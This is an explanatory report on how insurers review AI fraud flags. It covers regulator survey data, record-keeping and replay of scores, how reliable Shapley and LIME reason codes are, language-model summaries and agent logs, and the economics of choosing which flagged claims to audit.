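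Even so, an insurer could easily run some tests, such as comparing how often reviewers clear flags in different areas. If they cleared 80% in one city and 50% in another, the model might be flagging too many honest people in the first city, or the reviewers there might be more lenient. The insurer could find out which by giving the same reviewers a sample of files from both cities, with the addresses removed.

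## What insurers report about their review

Insurers have told American regulators a fair amount about where they use AI, but much less about how well their staff check its output. Most of the information comes from four surveys that state regulators ran through the NAIC between 2021 and 2025, on motor, home, life and health insurance. The states ran the surveys under their legal powers to examine insurers, so most companies above a certain size had to answer. The results are stronger evidence than a typical vendor's survey, which covers whoever chose to respond and helps to sell a product, but they are still insurers' descriptions of themselves.

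### How many insurers use AI to find fraud

Cole, Fier and Marzen compiled the counts below in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (2026). The counts include insurers that are only planning or exploring the use of AI for fraud detection. The last column comes from the regulators' summaries.

| Insurance | Survey year | Insurers | Using, planning or exploring AI for fraud detection | How much the fraud models decide |
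|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 2021 | 193 | 112 (58%) | Referral models augment or support; other fraud models support |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 107 (55%) | Referral models mostly augment; other fraud models augment or support |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | No count | No split for fraud |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 60 (65%) | No split for fraud |

Many of these insurers didn't have a working system yet. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 42% of home insurers were already using AI to detect fraud, compared with the 55% in the table. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* lists 42 of the 93 health insurers (45%) as having fraud detection in production.

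Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives 70% for what seems to be the same group. He probably divided the 42 by the 60 insurers that use AI for fraud or intend to, leaving out the 33 that don't. In the staff report, the row for fraud detection matches the row for utilisation management (checking whether treatment is appropriate) in every column, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

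The four surveys also defined AI differently. Regulators excluded generalised linear models from the motor and home surveys but included them in the life and health surveys. A home insurer that scored claims with logistic regression could say it didn't use AI, while a health insurer with the same kind of model would say it did, so the higher figure for health insurance doesn't show that health insurers are further ahead in adopting AI.

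All four surveys mostly did not cover fixed rules. An insurer whose only screening is to flag every claim made in a policy's first 30 days can therefore count as a company without AI.

The life survey has the least information about fraud, mentioning fraud detection only in a list of other uses, without a number. Cole and colleagues' other life figures also warrant caution, because they include 128 life insurers that use or may use AI in marketing but only 94 that use or may use AI at all.

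The number of insurers that use AI to detect fraud does not show how many flags come from models. Most insurers in the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud's survey still relied mainly on people to refer cases to their special investigations units, so an insurer can truthfully report having an AI fraud system that produces only a small share of its referrals.

### Which decisions insurers leave to people

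Like the Supplement, the surveys sort models by whether they support a decision, augment it with a suggested answer, or automate it. Insurers mainly use fraud models to refer claims for further investigation. According to Gaffney, most referral models in home insurance augment human decisions. NAIC's summary of the motor survey describes a mix of augmentation and support. By these accounts, a person normally decides what happens to a flagged claim, and in home insurance that person usually sees a suggested answer first.

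These categories don't fit every arrangement. An insurer might send all claims that score above 0.9 straight to the SIU, bypassing the handlers. It could call the model automated, because nobody decides on the referral. It could also say that the model augments a human decision, because an investigator still decides whether to uphold the suspicion. The insurer would probably also choose "augments" if handlers triaged the flags first, although the SIU's workload would be very different. If the hypothetical model produces 4,340 flags from 100,000 claims, direct referral would send investigators all 4,340, while triage could cut that to a few hundred.

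Insurers seem more willing to automate decisions that favour the customer. Cole and colleagues report that some use AI to identify and fast-track claims with a low fraud risk. Among the 76 companies that sell individual health policies, Humphreys counts 29 that use, plan or are exploring automatic decisions on claims that aren't fraudulent, and 38 that do the same for detecting and referring suspicious ones. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, one insurer describes a similar approach to prior authorisation, where a doctor asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance. The insurer intended its model to approve requests automatically or pass them to a person, but never to refuse them.

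Human review of flagged claims is a sensible way to protect honest customers, because the software can't refuse a claim by itself. But nobody reviews the claims the model passes, including any fraudulent ones it missed.

The health survey also asked insurers what percentage of their AI algorithms, for all purposes, fell into each category. Of the 84 that answered, 54 reported no automation. Those 54 include 14 that put everything under "other", some of which explained that they were still exploring AI or didn't use it for decisions. Without those 14, the figure is 40 out of 70. Only two insurers put automation as high as 75%.

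A percentage of algorithms is also a poor measure of how many customers are affected. An insurer with nineteen models that advise staff on rare cases and one that settles a million routine claims would report 5% automation. One insurer called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it should count decisions or weigh them by their impact.

Reviewers may also rely on other models. In the motor survey, 96 insurers used AI to give claims handlers information, and 55 used it to estimate losses from images. A handler who doubts a fraud flag might check the damage estimate and find that it supports the flag. If both models used the same misleading photograph, their agreement would add very little evidence, and asking the garage would be a better check.

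Insurers' fraud models often come from outside the company. Third parties built 89% of home insurers' models for detecting fraud in third-party liability claims, compared with 60% for motor insurers. A handler can ask a colleague why an in-house model flagged a claim, but with a bought model the answer depends on what the vendor has agreed to explain.

### Applications get more automatic decisions

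In *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023), regulators compared how much models decide in pricing and underwriting. The share of models that automate the decision was 48% in life insurance, 47% in home and 38% in motor. Fraud referral models, by contrast, mostly leave the decision to a person.

Some of these underwriting models do work close to fraud detection. One of the main uses in home insurance is to check whether the policy characteristics a customer reported are accurate or likely to be true. This check can raise an underwriting alert, for example when an applicant describes a house as permanently occupied but other data suggest it is empty. The regulators counted this use under underwriting, so the 55% for fraud detection doesn't include it.

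The surveys don't show how many people lose cover through such a check without a human decision. The automation figures cover all pricing and underwriting models, including those that only set a price. The home survey also groups models that refuse applicants automatically with models that only contribute to a person's decision to refuse. An insurer that sends every suspected misstatement to an underwriter and one that rejects those applicants automatically could both be in that group.

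Customers may have limited ways to challenge the result. In the health survey, 24 of 84 insurers said they had a process for applicants to contest an adverse underwriting decision, and 19 kept a log of how many decisions people contested. These numbers may be low partly because American law stops most major medical insurers from refusing applicants because of their health, so some companies may have made few adverse decisions. For an insurer that does refuse people, a log is one of the easiest ways to find out whether its reviewers are making mistakes.

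Regulators also asked home insurers whether customers could challenge or correct their data beyond what federal credit-reporting law requires. Many skipped the question. Of those that answered, just over 40% said yes for fraud detection. Hardly any told customers which data they used, or why, beyond what the law required. If an insurer has recorded someone else's burglary claim under a customer's name and she doesn't know it, she can't point out the error to the reviewer.

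### Insurers in their own words

NAIC's press release on the health survey reports that insurers have integrated human oversight into AI-driven decisions. Regulators asked insurers how human intelligence influences decisions and how much human intervention takes place. The staff report lists seven answers, but none deals specifically with fraud or gives a number.

In the clearest answer, an insurer describes a policy of having a person review AI output before anyone acts on it, for projects with a significant risk of harming patients or members. Another insurer has a "human agency standard" that sets out, based on risk, when a person must be involved. A third says AI may inform human decisions but shouldn't replace them, and that a review board checks how each model involves people. At least one respondent answered only that its governance committee provides guidance on AI use, which doesn't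 address the question.

Elsewhere in the survey, several insurers promise a human decision before a refusal. One says its staff make the final decision in all clinical matters where a member's services would be denied, reduced or changed. Another says that a person makes any decision to deny a prior authorisation. These commitments concern medical treatment, where a clinician's judgement carries special weight and is required by California law. They don't show that a motor insurer gives the same protection to a driver whose claim looks staged.

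Besides describing who decides, one insurer lists several checks it may require for a model, including tools that monitor how long decisions take. The tools are meant to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. An examiner who agrees with forty recommendations in a row after four seconds each probably hasn't read the files. The insurer doesn't report what its tools found.

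The survey was confidential, so all these answers are anonymous. Discovery Life and Fremtind have released some figures under their own names, including how common fraud is among Discovery Life's claims and how few claims Fremtind investigates. Neither figure shows how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

### What AM Best hears from insurers

The rating agency AM Best talks to many companies about how they manage risk. After AM Best's Edin Imsirovic gave a presentation to the NAIC working group in August 2026, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked him whether insurers were putting their AI procedures in writing. According to NAIC's draft minutes, Imsirovic replied that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. Ommen asked whether he was hearing this in conversation or seeing it in written procedures. Imsirovic said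 he mostly heard it in conversation and hadn't seen a great deal of documentation.

AM Best has no official process for collecting information on AI governance, and some companies volunteer more than others. The lack of documents could therefore mean that insurers don't have them, or only that nobody asked for them. His account is still useful because he has heard the same assurance from many companies and has little to gain by repeating it.

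About half of home insurers said they had documented matters such as fairness and accountability in a governance programme, compared with roughly a quarter of motor insurers in an earlier survey. By 2025, nearly 92% of health insurers said they had principles modelled on the NAIC's. But an insurer can adopt principles quickly and still lack a record of how its handlers treated last year's flags, which takes a year of work to build.

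Companies may also mean different things by AI when they talk to AM Best. Imsirovic said they typically tell him that they don't use it for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. Yet 47% of home insurers told regulators in 2023 that they used AI for underwriting.

His main criticism was that too many companies add AI tools without redesigning the work around them. A pilot goes well, more people start using the tool, and the company notices only later that its process never caught up. In a claims department, a new fraud model might double the number of flags while the same six handlers keep their old targets for closing claims, leaving them half as much time to review each flag.

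For a model that scores or flags cases, Imsirovic would look for signs that the insurer acts on its monitoring, such as changing a threshold, restricting the model's use or adding human review when results get worse. He described a dashboard that never leads to changes as weak evidence.

### What a truthful answer leaves out

Self-report is reasonably good evidence of simple facts, such as whether an insurer has a fraud model, whether it bought the model from a vendor and whether it has a written policy. The insurer knows these facts, and examiners can easily check them, which gives it a reason to answer accurately. The states behind the health survey also agreed not to use the responses to judge whether companies were complying with the law, so insurers had less reason to hide problems.

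The quality of review is much harder to report. Two insurers could use the same model and get the same 4,340 flags, 2,940 of them on honest customers. At the first, handlers spend 15 minutes on each flag, or 1,085 hours, and clear 2,700 of the honest customers. At the second, they spend one minute on each, or about 72 hours, and clear 200. Both insurers could truthfully say in a survey that the model augments a human decision, and the survey would put them in the same category.

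Three figures would help to tell them apart: how many flags were false positives, how often reviewers overrode the system, and how long they spent on each flag. Neither Cole and colleagues' review of the four surveys nor the regulators' memos on home and health insurance give any of these figures for fraud. The second insurer might not know its figures. Its managers can see that handlers close flags on time, but they can't count the honest customers whom handlers failed to clear unless someone reopens those cases.

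Some of the missing information may come out in court, because a court can order an insurer to hand over its claim records, including how long each reviewer spent on a file. Cole and colleagues describe two lawsuits about insurers' algorithms. In one, Black homeowners blame State Farm's algorithmic tools for racial disparities in how it processed claims. The other accuses Cigna of using an algorithm to reject health claims without a doctor's review. Both are allegations, and the Cigna case isn't about fraud.

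## Records needed to reconstruct a flag

A court or an ombudsman can only examine records that the insurer kept. If a customer complains six months after a flag, the claims system may hold only the score, the data behind it may have changed, and the handler may have left. An outsider then has to find out what the software computed, why the insurer built it that way, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the result.

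The calculation, the model's design and the reviewer's verdict each need their own evidence. An outsider can check the calculation by running it again on the same inputs. The reasons for the design are in documents about the model as a whole, such as the test results that led managers to set the threshold at 0.80 and not 0.70. Only the reviewer can explain the verdict, and a reason written down the same day is more reliable than one recalled at a hearing. Good evidence on one point can easily be mistaken for evidence on another. If a rerun gives the same score, the insurer has shown that it reported the calculation correctly, but the model could still be unfair, and the reviewer might never have opened the file.

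American supervisors have asked mostly about model design. In an early draft of its questionnaire for examiners, NAIC asked for the name of each high-risk model but not its version. In version 5.0 of the questionnaire, NAIC (2026) asks for both, and also how the insurer makes its models explainable. An insurer could probably answer all these questions about its models and still be unable to explain an individual flag.

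### A sample record

The record below is for an invented motor claim.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs at scoring, 14 April 2026, 10:13 | Policy start: 6 April 2026. Garage: G-114, linked to two claims recorded as fraud |
| Data sources | Policy database; claims network as of 13 April, with the reference numbers of the two linked claims |
| Versions | Fraud model 4.2; rule set 17; software and hardware settings |
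| Rules met | Claim within 30 days of policy start |
| Score and threshold | 0.86; threshold 0.80 |
| Reason codes | Linked garage, +0.43; new policy, +0.33; reference score 0.10 |
| Routing | To a claims handler at 10:14; to the SIU on 16 April |
| What the reviewers saw | Score, reason codes and claim form, but not the two linked claims. The handler had the file open for 11 minutes |
| Evidence gathered | Scene photographs dated 13 April; repair estimate; note of a call with the customer |
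| Verdict and reasons, 5 May | Unresolved. The photographs confirm a collision but can't show whether the door damage is older |
| Appeal, 2 June | The customer shows that the policy replaced one she had held since 2023. A second reviewer clears the flag on 9 June and corrects the start date. The old date stays on file |

The entry on what the reviewers saw is easy to leave out, because claims systems usually store what is in a file and not what was on the screen. In this case, the handler and the investigator knew that the garage had a link to fraud, but they couldn't see the two claims behind it. They couldn't tell whether the garage had staged the damage in both or had only repaired two cars for a dishonest customer. Without this entry, an outsider might blame the reviewers for ignoring information they never had.

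When the insurer corrects a wrong policy start date, it also keeps a record of the old one. The customer is entitled to an accurate policy record, but if the insurer overwrites the old date, nobody can later work out why the claim was flagged as coming from a new policy.

### Rerunning the score

A replay test reruns a stored case and compares the result with the original. Suppose that fraud model 4.2 uses only two yes-or-no inputs and gives these scores:

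| | Older policy | Policy under 30 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Garage without a link | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Linked garage | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The tester loads the archived model and rules, enters the saved inputs, and checks that the score is 0.86 and the claim is flagged. The tester then repeats the run with inputs from today's databases. If the saved inputs reproduce the score and today's don't, the data have changed. If the saved inputs give a different score, the problem is in the model, the software or the record.

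The simplest reason a reconstruction fails is that the original data have been overwritten. After the appeal, the policy database contains the 2023 start date, so recalculating the score from that database gives 0.40 and no flag. An outsider might conclude that the insurer had invented the original score.

Network links change too, even when nobody edits the claim. If investigators clear the garage in May, the second input becomes "no" and the score on the original start date falls to 0.30. A replay can also become circular if the insurer records this claim as fraud and then reruns it on the updated network, because the claim then counts as evidence against its own garage. Saving the input's value is enough to reproduce the score, but an outsider also needs the claims that created the link to check whether it was sound.

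Two computers running the same model on the same inputs can round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often this changes a decision, using public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. A decision can flip only if the gap between the score and the threshold is no larger than the numerical error. In their tests, changes in arithmetic alone never flipped a decision by logistic regression or decision trees. With ordinary 32-bit precision, no model built for tabular data gave a score more than a millionth away from the reference score. So if a replay of a tree-based fraud model gives 0.85 where the record has 0.86, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the insurer should look for a changed input or version.

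Language models are more sensitive. A faster, less precise setting flipped 41 of a small model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets only partly overlapped. A compressed format that companies commonly use flipped up to 4.1% of decisions on one of the four tasks. Repeat runs on an unchanged set-up gave the same decisions, which is a good reason for recording the numerical precision, software versions, type of processor, and how the system groups cases into batches. Zhang and Chu admit that every record in their own study is incomplete by this standard.

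A vendor can make replay impossible by withdrawing the model. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined 22 retirements of commercial AI models at three providers and found a median life of about 16 months. A customer could still be contesting a five-year entry in the Insurance Fraud Register long after the vendor has retired the model behind it. The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to keep a model running, even for high-risk systems, a category that excludes most fraud models. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months.

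A vendor's newer model is a poor substitute for the version that raised the flag. On 50 approve-or-decline cases, the replacement that one hosting company recommended reversed 19 of the old model's decisions, 18 of them from approval to refusal. Ku and Siddiqui made this comparison after the fact from existing outputs, and the two models ran with different settings, so the 38% reversal rate is approximate. It is still far too high for an insurer to treat a new model's output as a replay of an old flag. A contract could require the vendor to archive each version and rerun it on request.

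### How Shapley values divide a score

A reason code is a short stored statement of the inputs that contributed most to a score. To write one, the insurer needs a way to measure contributions. Many use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP, a popular software package, applies the idea to models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the basic equation:

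f(x) = E(f(X)) + Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

Here f(x) is the score of the case, E(f(X)) is the average score over a set of reference cases, and each Φ is the contribution of one of the d inputs.

The two-input model shows how the division works. To keep the arithmetic short, the reference is a single claim on an older policy with an unlinked garage, which scores 0.10. The flagged claim scores 0.86, so there is 0.76 to divide. If the policy changes first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and changing the garage then takes it to 0.86. The new policy has added 0.20 and the garage 0.56. If the garage changes first, it adds 0.30 and the policy then adds 0.46. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

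New policy: (0.20 + 0.46) ÷ 2 = 0.33

Linked garage: (0.56 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.43

These are the figures in the sample record, and they add up to 0.86 with the reference score. A real model has many more inputs, so the software averages over far more orders, or a sample of them. It also averages over many reference cases.

Neither fact alone would have raised a flag, although the reason codes make them look like separate pieces of evidence. A new policy with an unlinked garage scores 0.30, and an older policy with a linked garage scores 0.40. The combination adds a further 0.26, which the method splits evenly between the two facts. A handler who sees only "+0.43" and "+0.33" can't tell that disproving either fact would remove the flag.

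The result also depends on the reference claim. In a town where one linked garage does most of the repairs, the insurer might choose a reference claim that involves that garage and scores 0.40. The new policy then contributes 0.46 and the garage contributes nothing. The main reason code has disappeared, even though the claim, the model and the score have not changed. An insurer that stores reason codes without the reference claims is missing part of the calculation.

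Related inputs can also make the calculated contributions inaccurate. The software calculates contributions by mixing values from the flagged case with values from reference cases, and some mixtures are impossible, such as a week-old policy with three years of claims. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites work by Aas and colleagues showing that Shapley values become inaccurate when the software treats related inputs as independent. Patel also cites Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can exploit the impossible cases to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations.

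Even a perfect attribution explains only why the model gave a claim its score. "New policy, +0.33" means that the model scores claims higher when the policy is new, which is no evidence that this customer's door was already damaged on 6 April. A reviewer who copies the reason code into the verdict therefore records why the software flagged the claim, but nothing about whether the suspicion was right.

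### Tests of stability and faithfulness

Patel tested how much attributions change when the data change slightly. He trained a model on American census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, froze it, and then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8–5.8% of the 120 people. For 45–94% of the 120, the predicted class stayed the same, but the change in age's SHAP value was larger than 95% of the changes caused by rerunning SHAP with different random numbers.

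The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three were usually the same. This suggests that the order of an insurer's reason codes is more stable than the figures beside them. The test used one dataset and altered one input. Banding also changed the age the model received, so some of the variation was a correct response to that change.

Patel was following up *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, in which Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found this sensitivity in SHAP and warned that a company could use it to make a discriminatory model look neutral. An insurer that groups policy ages into bands should therefore record the bands and who chose them.

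An explanation can be the same every time and still be wrong about the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given case. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, checks whether the score stays about the same when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept, and another, comprehensiveness, checks whether the score falls when those inputs are removed.

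Suppose a different fraud model receives the policy's age twice, once in days and once as a yes-or-no field, and either field alone gives a score of 0.70. A linked garage alone gives 0.26, and all the inputs together give 0.86. A reason code that names the age in days does well on sufficiency, because that input alone preserves a score of 0.70. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because removing that input doesn't change the score while the other age field remains. A code that names the garage does worse on sufficiency, because the garage alone preserves only 0.26, but better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score to 0.70. Both measures are valid, but a handler who wants to know which fact to disprove needs comprehensiveness, which here would also show that disproving one copy of the age isn't enough.

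American lenders have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposal to choose those reasons by Shapley value and concluded that the purpose of the notice justified some of the bank's choices but left others open. An insurer that uses reason codes faces similar choices, such as how many inputs to list, and should write down the rule it uses.

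A single SHAP value can also be unrepresentative. In a heart disease model that Günther and colleagues examined, the SHAP value for age was positive for some patients and negative for others of nearly the same age with similar records. In another example, the SHAP values rose with age, although raising one patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. They propose an "explanation card" that shows the values for the 50 most similar cases and how much the prediction moves when the input changes. For the motor claim, a card would show that the effect of a new policy depends on the garage.

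The test closest to insurance uses card payments. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) drew 30 samples of 200 transactions and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs in each. Agreement between the rankings was 0.99 out of 1 for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, and 0.50 for a neural network that reads transactions in sequence. They recommend the tree model's explanations for regulatory records.

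That recommendation goes a little too far because the test compared overall rankings across samples, which doesn't show that the reasons for a single flag are stable. The preprint describes the neural network's sufficiency result with five inputs, 0.49, as close to chance, but XGBoost's was 0.50. The two explanation methods tried on the neural network also agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.49.

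LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, generates cases close to the real one and fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores for them. In Patel's test, it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. *Regional Explanations* (2026), a paper on German credit data, found that LIME's results could change a lot after a small change to the setting that defines "close". The record of a reason code should therefore include the method's name, its settings and the random seed.

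### Summaries, agents and generated reasons

Reviewers may read a language model's summary of a file instead of the file itself. According to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that insurers use AI to help claims handlers with summaries. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, are mostly still in early pilots and lower-stakes roles.

Suppose a summary of a 60-page file leaves out a towing bill dated before the policy began, and the handler clears the claim. An outsider with only the file would think the handler had missed the bill, but one who also had the summary could see that the handler never read about it. To find out why the model left it out, the outsider would also need the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, and the documents as the system retrieved them, since the bill might have arrived as an unreadable scan. Imsirovic likewise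 said that a company that doesn't know which prompts it uses will find the output harder to explain.

For an agent, the insurer also has to log each action: the time, the tool, the data sent, the reply, and whether a person approved it. An agent might ask a garage for photographs, get no reply within two days and route the claim to the SIU. Without a log, the investigator can't tell that the suspicion began with an unanswered email. Some agents carry information from one task to the next, so the log also needs to include what was in the agent's memory at the time.

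A version number doesn't fully describe an AI claims agent. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attempted simulated cyberattacks. Letting the models process ten times as much text improved their performance by 59%, with no retraining. An insurer could likewise change how its claims agent behaves by altering the agent's limits, tools or permissions, while the model's name in the inventory stayed the same.

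A saved copy of the model's own explanation does not establish the reason for the flag. A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by producing likely words, and those words need not match the calculation behind its recommendation. If the score came from a separate fraud model, the language model may receive only the number and the claim form, and it will name whatever on the form looks suspicious.

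The wording of a model's reason can also change when the same case is run again. Ku and Siddiqui report tests that put each case to a model three times at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In one family of models, the decision stayed the same but the wording of the reason changed in 38 of 100 combinations of model and case. The figure for another family was 22. Some of these changes may only be rephrasing, since the count includes any difference in the text. An insurer should at least save the rationale the reviewer read, rather than generate a new one when someone complains.

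A true rationale can also mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested how well language models explain denied requests when a written policy gives several reasons for the denial. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, named a real reason in 88% of 210 such cases, but its advice on how to fix the request would have worked in only 23%. When the prompt told it to list every reason, its advice would have worked in 84%. The equivalent in a fraud file would be a summary that mentions the new policy but omits the garage, so the flag would stay even after the customer explained the new policy.

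When the language model itself recommends the referral, the insurer can test the model's rationale by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. If the rationale is that the policy is new, but the model still recommends referral when the start date is changed to 2023, the rationale is at best incomplete. Several runs are better than one because the recommendation may vary by chance.

### What to keep and whom to show

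A complete record contains a lot of personal information, including medical reports, photographs and statements from neighbours. Most of it may concern honest people, since most flags can be false positives. A stored flag can also harm a claimant again if a handler sees it on the claimant's next claim and doesn't notice that a reviewer cleared it.

Insurers can reduce this risk and still keep the record. A replay needs only the inputs the model used, which may be a few dozen values, so the insurer can keep those longer than the medical reports. It can also hide cleared flags from claims handlers and exclude them from later scores. Once the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed, the insurer has little reason to keep most of the file. Deleting it earlier gives the customer some more privacy, but she may need the file to prove that the insurer was wrong.

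Attributions can themselves leak information. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained an attacker to tell from raw SHAP values whether a payment had been in a fraud model's training data. It was right 61.67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This was close to a worst case, because they deliberately made the model memorise its training data and the attacker learned from correctly labelled examples. A customer who receives two reason codes in a letter learns much less than an attacker with 40 exact values for each payment. The result is a reason to restrict access to the full attributions, particularly when insurers share them with each other.

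Trade secrecy mostly limits who can see a record. A vendor can keep its model private and still archive every version, and an examiner can watch the vendor rerun a case without receiving a copy of the model. The insurer then depends on the vendor to run the right version. Two safeguards are to deposit a copy with an independent custodian and to store a digital fingerprint of the model file on the day of the flag, which would reveal any later substitution. Insurers' answers to NAIC's questionnaire are already treated as confidential, and European courts can weigh a claimed secret against a customer's right to an explanation.

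The worry about helping fraudsters is more serious, because some red flags are easy to avoid once people know them. Someone who learns that claims in the first 30 days are flagged can wait until day 31, and a gang can switch garages. This is a reason not to publish thresholds and lists of suspect garages, but a much weaker reason not to tell one customer, after the investigation, which facts about her the insurer relied on. The woman in the sample record needed to know only that the insurer thought her policy was eight days old. She could then have sent the 2023 documents in April, while a fraudster who had really bought the policy that month would have had no genuine earlier documents to send.

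## Choosing which flags people review

A full fraud investigation takes hours of skilled work and can trouble an honest customer for weeks, so insurers have to decide which flags are worth investigating. Economists have mostly studied how much checking is worthwhile, while computer scientists have studied whether a model or a particular person should make each decision.

### The break-even point for a review

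Whether a review is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- p, the probability that the claim is fraudulent
- q, the chance that a review establishes the fraud if there is any
- L, the payment the insurer then saves
- c, the cost of the review
- h, the burden on an honest customer, expressed in money

If the claim is fraudulent, a review saves qL on average. If it is honest, which has probability 1 − p, the customer bears h. The insurer spends c either way. The review is therefore worthwhile when

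pqL > c + (1 − p)h

and moving the terms with p to one side gives

p(qL + h) > c + h.

The threshold for p is (c + h) ÷ (qL + h). Suppose a review costs $400 (c), imposes a $200 burden on an honest customer (h) and proves half of real frauds (q).

| Claim | Threshold | Threshold if h is left out |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 600 ÷ 4,200 = 14% | 400 ÷ 4,000 = 10% |
| $2,000 | 600 ÷ 1,200 = 50% | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |

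If an insurer leaves out h, the burden of a review on an honest customer, it will review some claims where customers lose more than it gains. Suppose an $8,000 claim has a 12% chance of being fraudulent. A review saves $480 on average and costs $400, so the insurer gains $80. But the claim has an 88% chance of being honest, so if h is $200, the expected burden on the customer is $176. Insurers can easily overlook h because it doesn't appear in their accounts.

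About 32% of the flags from the hypothetical fraud model were correct. On average, that justifies reviewing an $8,000 claim but not a $2,000 one. For a claim below $800, this kind of review doesn't pay even if the claim is certainly fraudulent, because the expected saving is less than the $400 the review costs.

Cheaper checks have much lower thresholds. If a phone call costs $20, causes the customer $5 of inconvenience and exposes one fraud in ten, it is worth making on an $8,000 claim when the chance of fraud is above about 3%. This is a good reason for handlers to triage flags before the SIU sees them. Poor reviews raise the threshold, from 14% to 27% if rushed investigators establish only a quarter of frauds.

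The formula also assumes that reviewers never refuse an honest claim. If they wrongly refuse 2% of honest $8,000 claims, h rises by an expected loss of $160 and the threshold rises to 17%. A fraud score can serve as p only if it is a real probability, meaning that about 14 in 100 claims with a score of 0.14 are fraudulent. This is hard to check when the insurer investigates very few of those claims.

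### Why an insurer would audit at a loss

The formula treats each claim separately, but people who expect an investigation may be less likely to cheat. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) includes this effect in a model of insurance fraud.

In their model, each policyholder has a "moral cost" of cheating, which the insurer can't observe. People file a false claim if the expected gain outweighs that cost, so fewer cheat when they are more likely to be caught. The insurer sees a combination of red flags on each claim and ranks the combinations by how much more common they are in fraudulent claims than in honest ones. It then investigates claims ranked above a cut-off, which it chooses to minimise the total cost of investigations and of paying fraudulent claims it misses.

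The best policy is to send every claim above the cut-off to the SIU and pay the rest. Earlier theory recommended random audits because nobody would cheat if an audit were certain, and the insurer could then save money by auditing a little less. Dionne and colleagues reconcile the two ideas by noting that customers can't fully control which red flags their claims raise, so even under a fixed rule, being audited is still a matter of chance for them.

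Deterrence lowers the threshold for auditing a claim. The model uses data from a large European motor insurer, where the average claim cost €1,284 and an audit cost €280. In the model, audits always reveal the truth and the burden on honest customers is left out, so q is 1 and h is 0 in the formula above, and the threshold is 280 ÷ 1,284, or 22%. Suppose that each audit of a fraudulent claim also deters other fraud worth €400 (an invented figure). The threshold falls to 280 ÷ 1,684, or 17%. Auditing a claim with an 18% chance of fraud saves €231 on average, which is €49 less than the audit costs, but it also deters an average of €72 of other fraud, which more than covers the difference.

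The insurer has to commit to such audits in advance. By the time a claim arrives, the customer has already decided whether to cheat, and a handler who looks only at that file would save €49 by skipping the audit. If handlers always did this and customers found out, the deterrent would disappear. Dionne and colleagues conclude that insurers shouldn't run the SIU as a profit centre. They also advise paying investigators a larger bonus where success is less likely, because with a flat bonus for every fraud caught, investigators would neglect the customer groups in which they catch fewer people.

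In the calibration, the insurer audits 9.23% of its claims. Of those audits, 57.8% find fraud, and they catch 67% of all fraudulent claims. On 500,000 claims, the insurer saves €21 million out of €51 million lost to fraud. It also investigates about 19,500 honest customers. If an investigation cost each of them €200, the total would be €3.9 million, nearly a fifth of the saving.

These results probably overstate what audits can achieve. The 673 files counted as fraudulent include some that were only suspected. The assumption of perfect audits is also unrealistic. Fremtind closed more suspicious claims for lack of evidence than it found to be fraudulent. If audits proved only half of frauds, the 22% threshold would double to 44%. Fremtind also investigates claims at roughly a hundredth of the rate in the calibration.

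The calibration also contains no evidence on deterrence, because its data don't show how customers respond to audits. The main results therefore assume that audits have no deterrent effect. The theory gives a good reason to audit some claims at a loss, but to know how many, an insurer would have to measure how its own customers respond.

### Different thresholds for different customers

In the model, the best cut-off is lower for groups that commit more fraud or respond more strongly to audits, so the insurer should investigate their members on weaker suspicion. Among policyholders with third-party cover only, 10.01% of claims were fraudulent, and the insurer would audit 15.84% under the model. In the comparison group, 5.83% were fraudulent and it would audit 6.44%. An honest driver who can afford only third-party cover is therefore more likely to be investigated because of what other people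 with the same cover have done. Dionne and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination law may restrict how insurers set premiums and cover by customer type, and an insurer would need to check whether the law also restricts audits.

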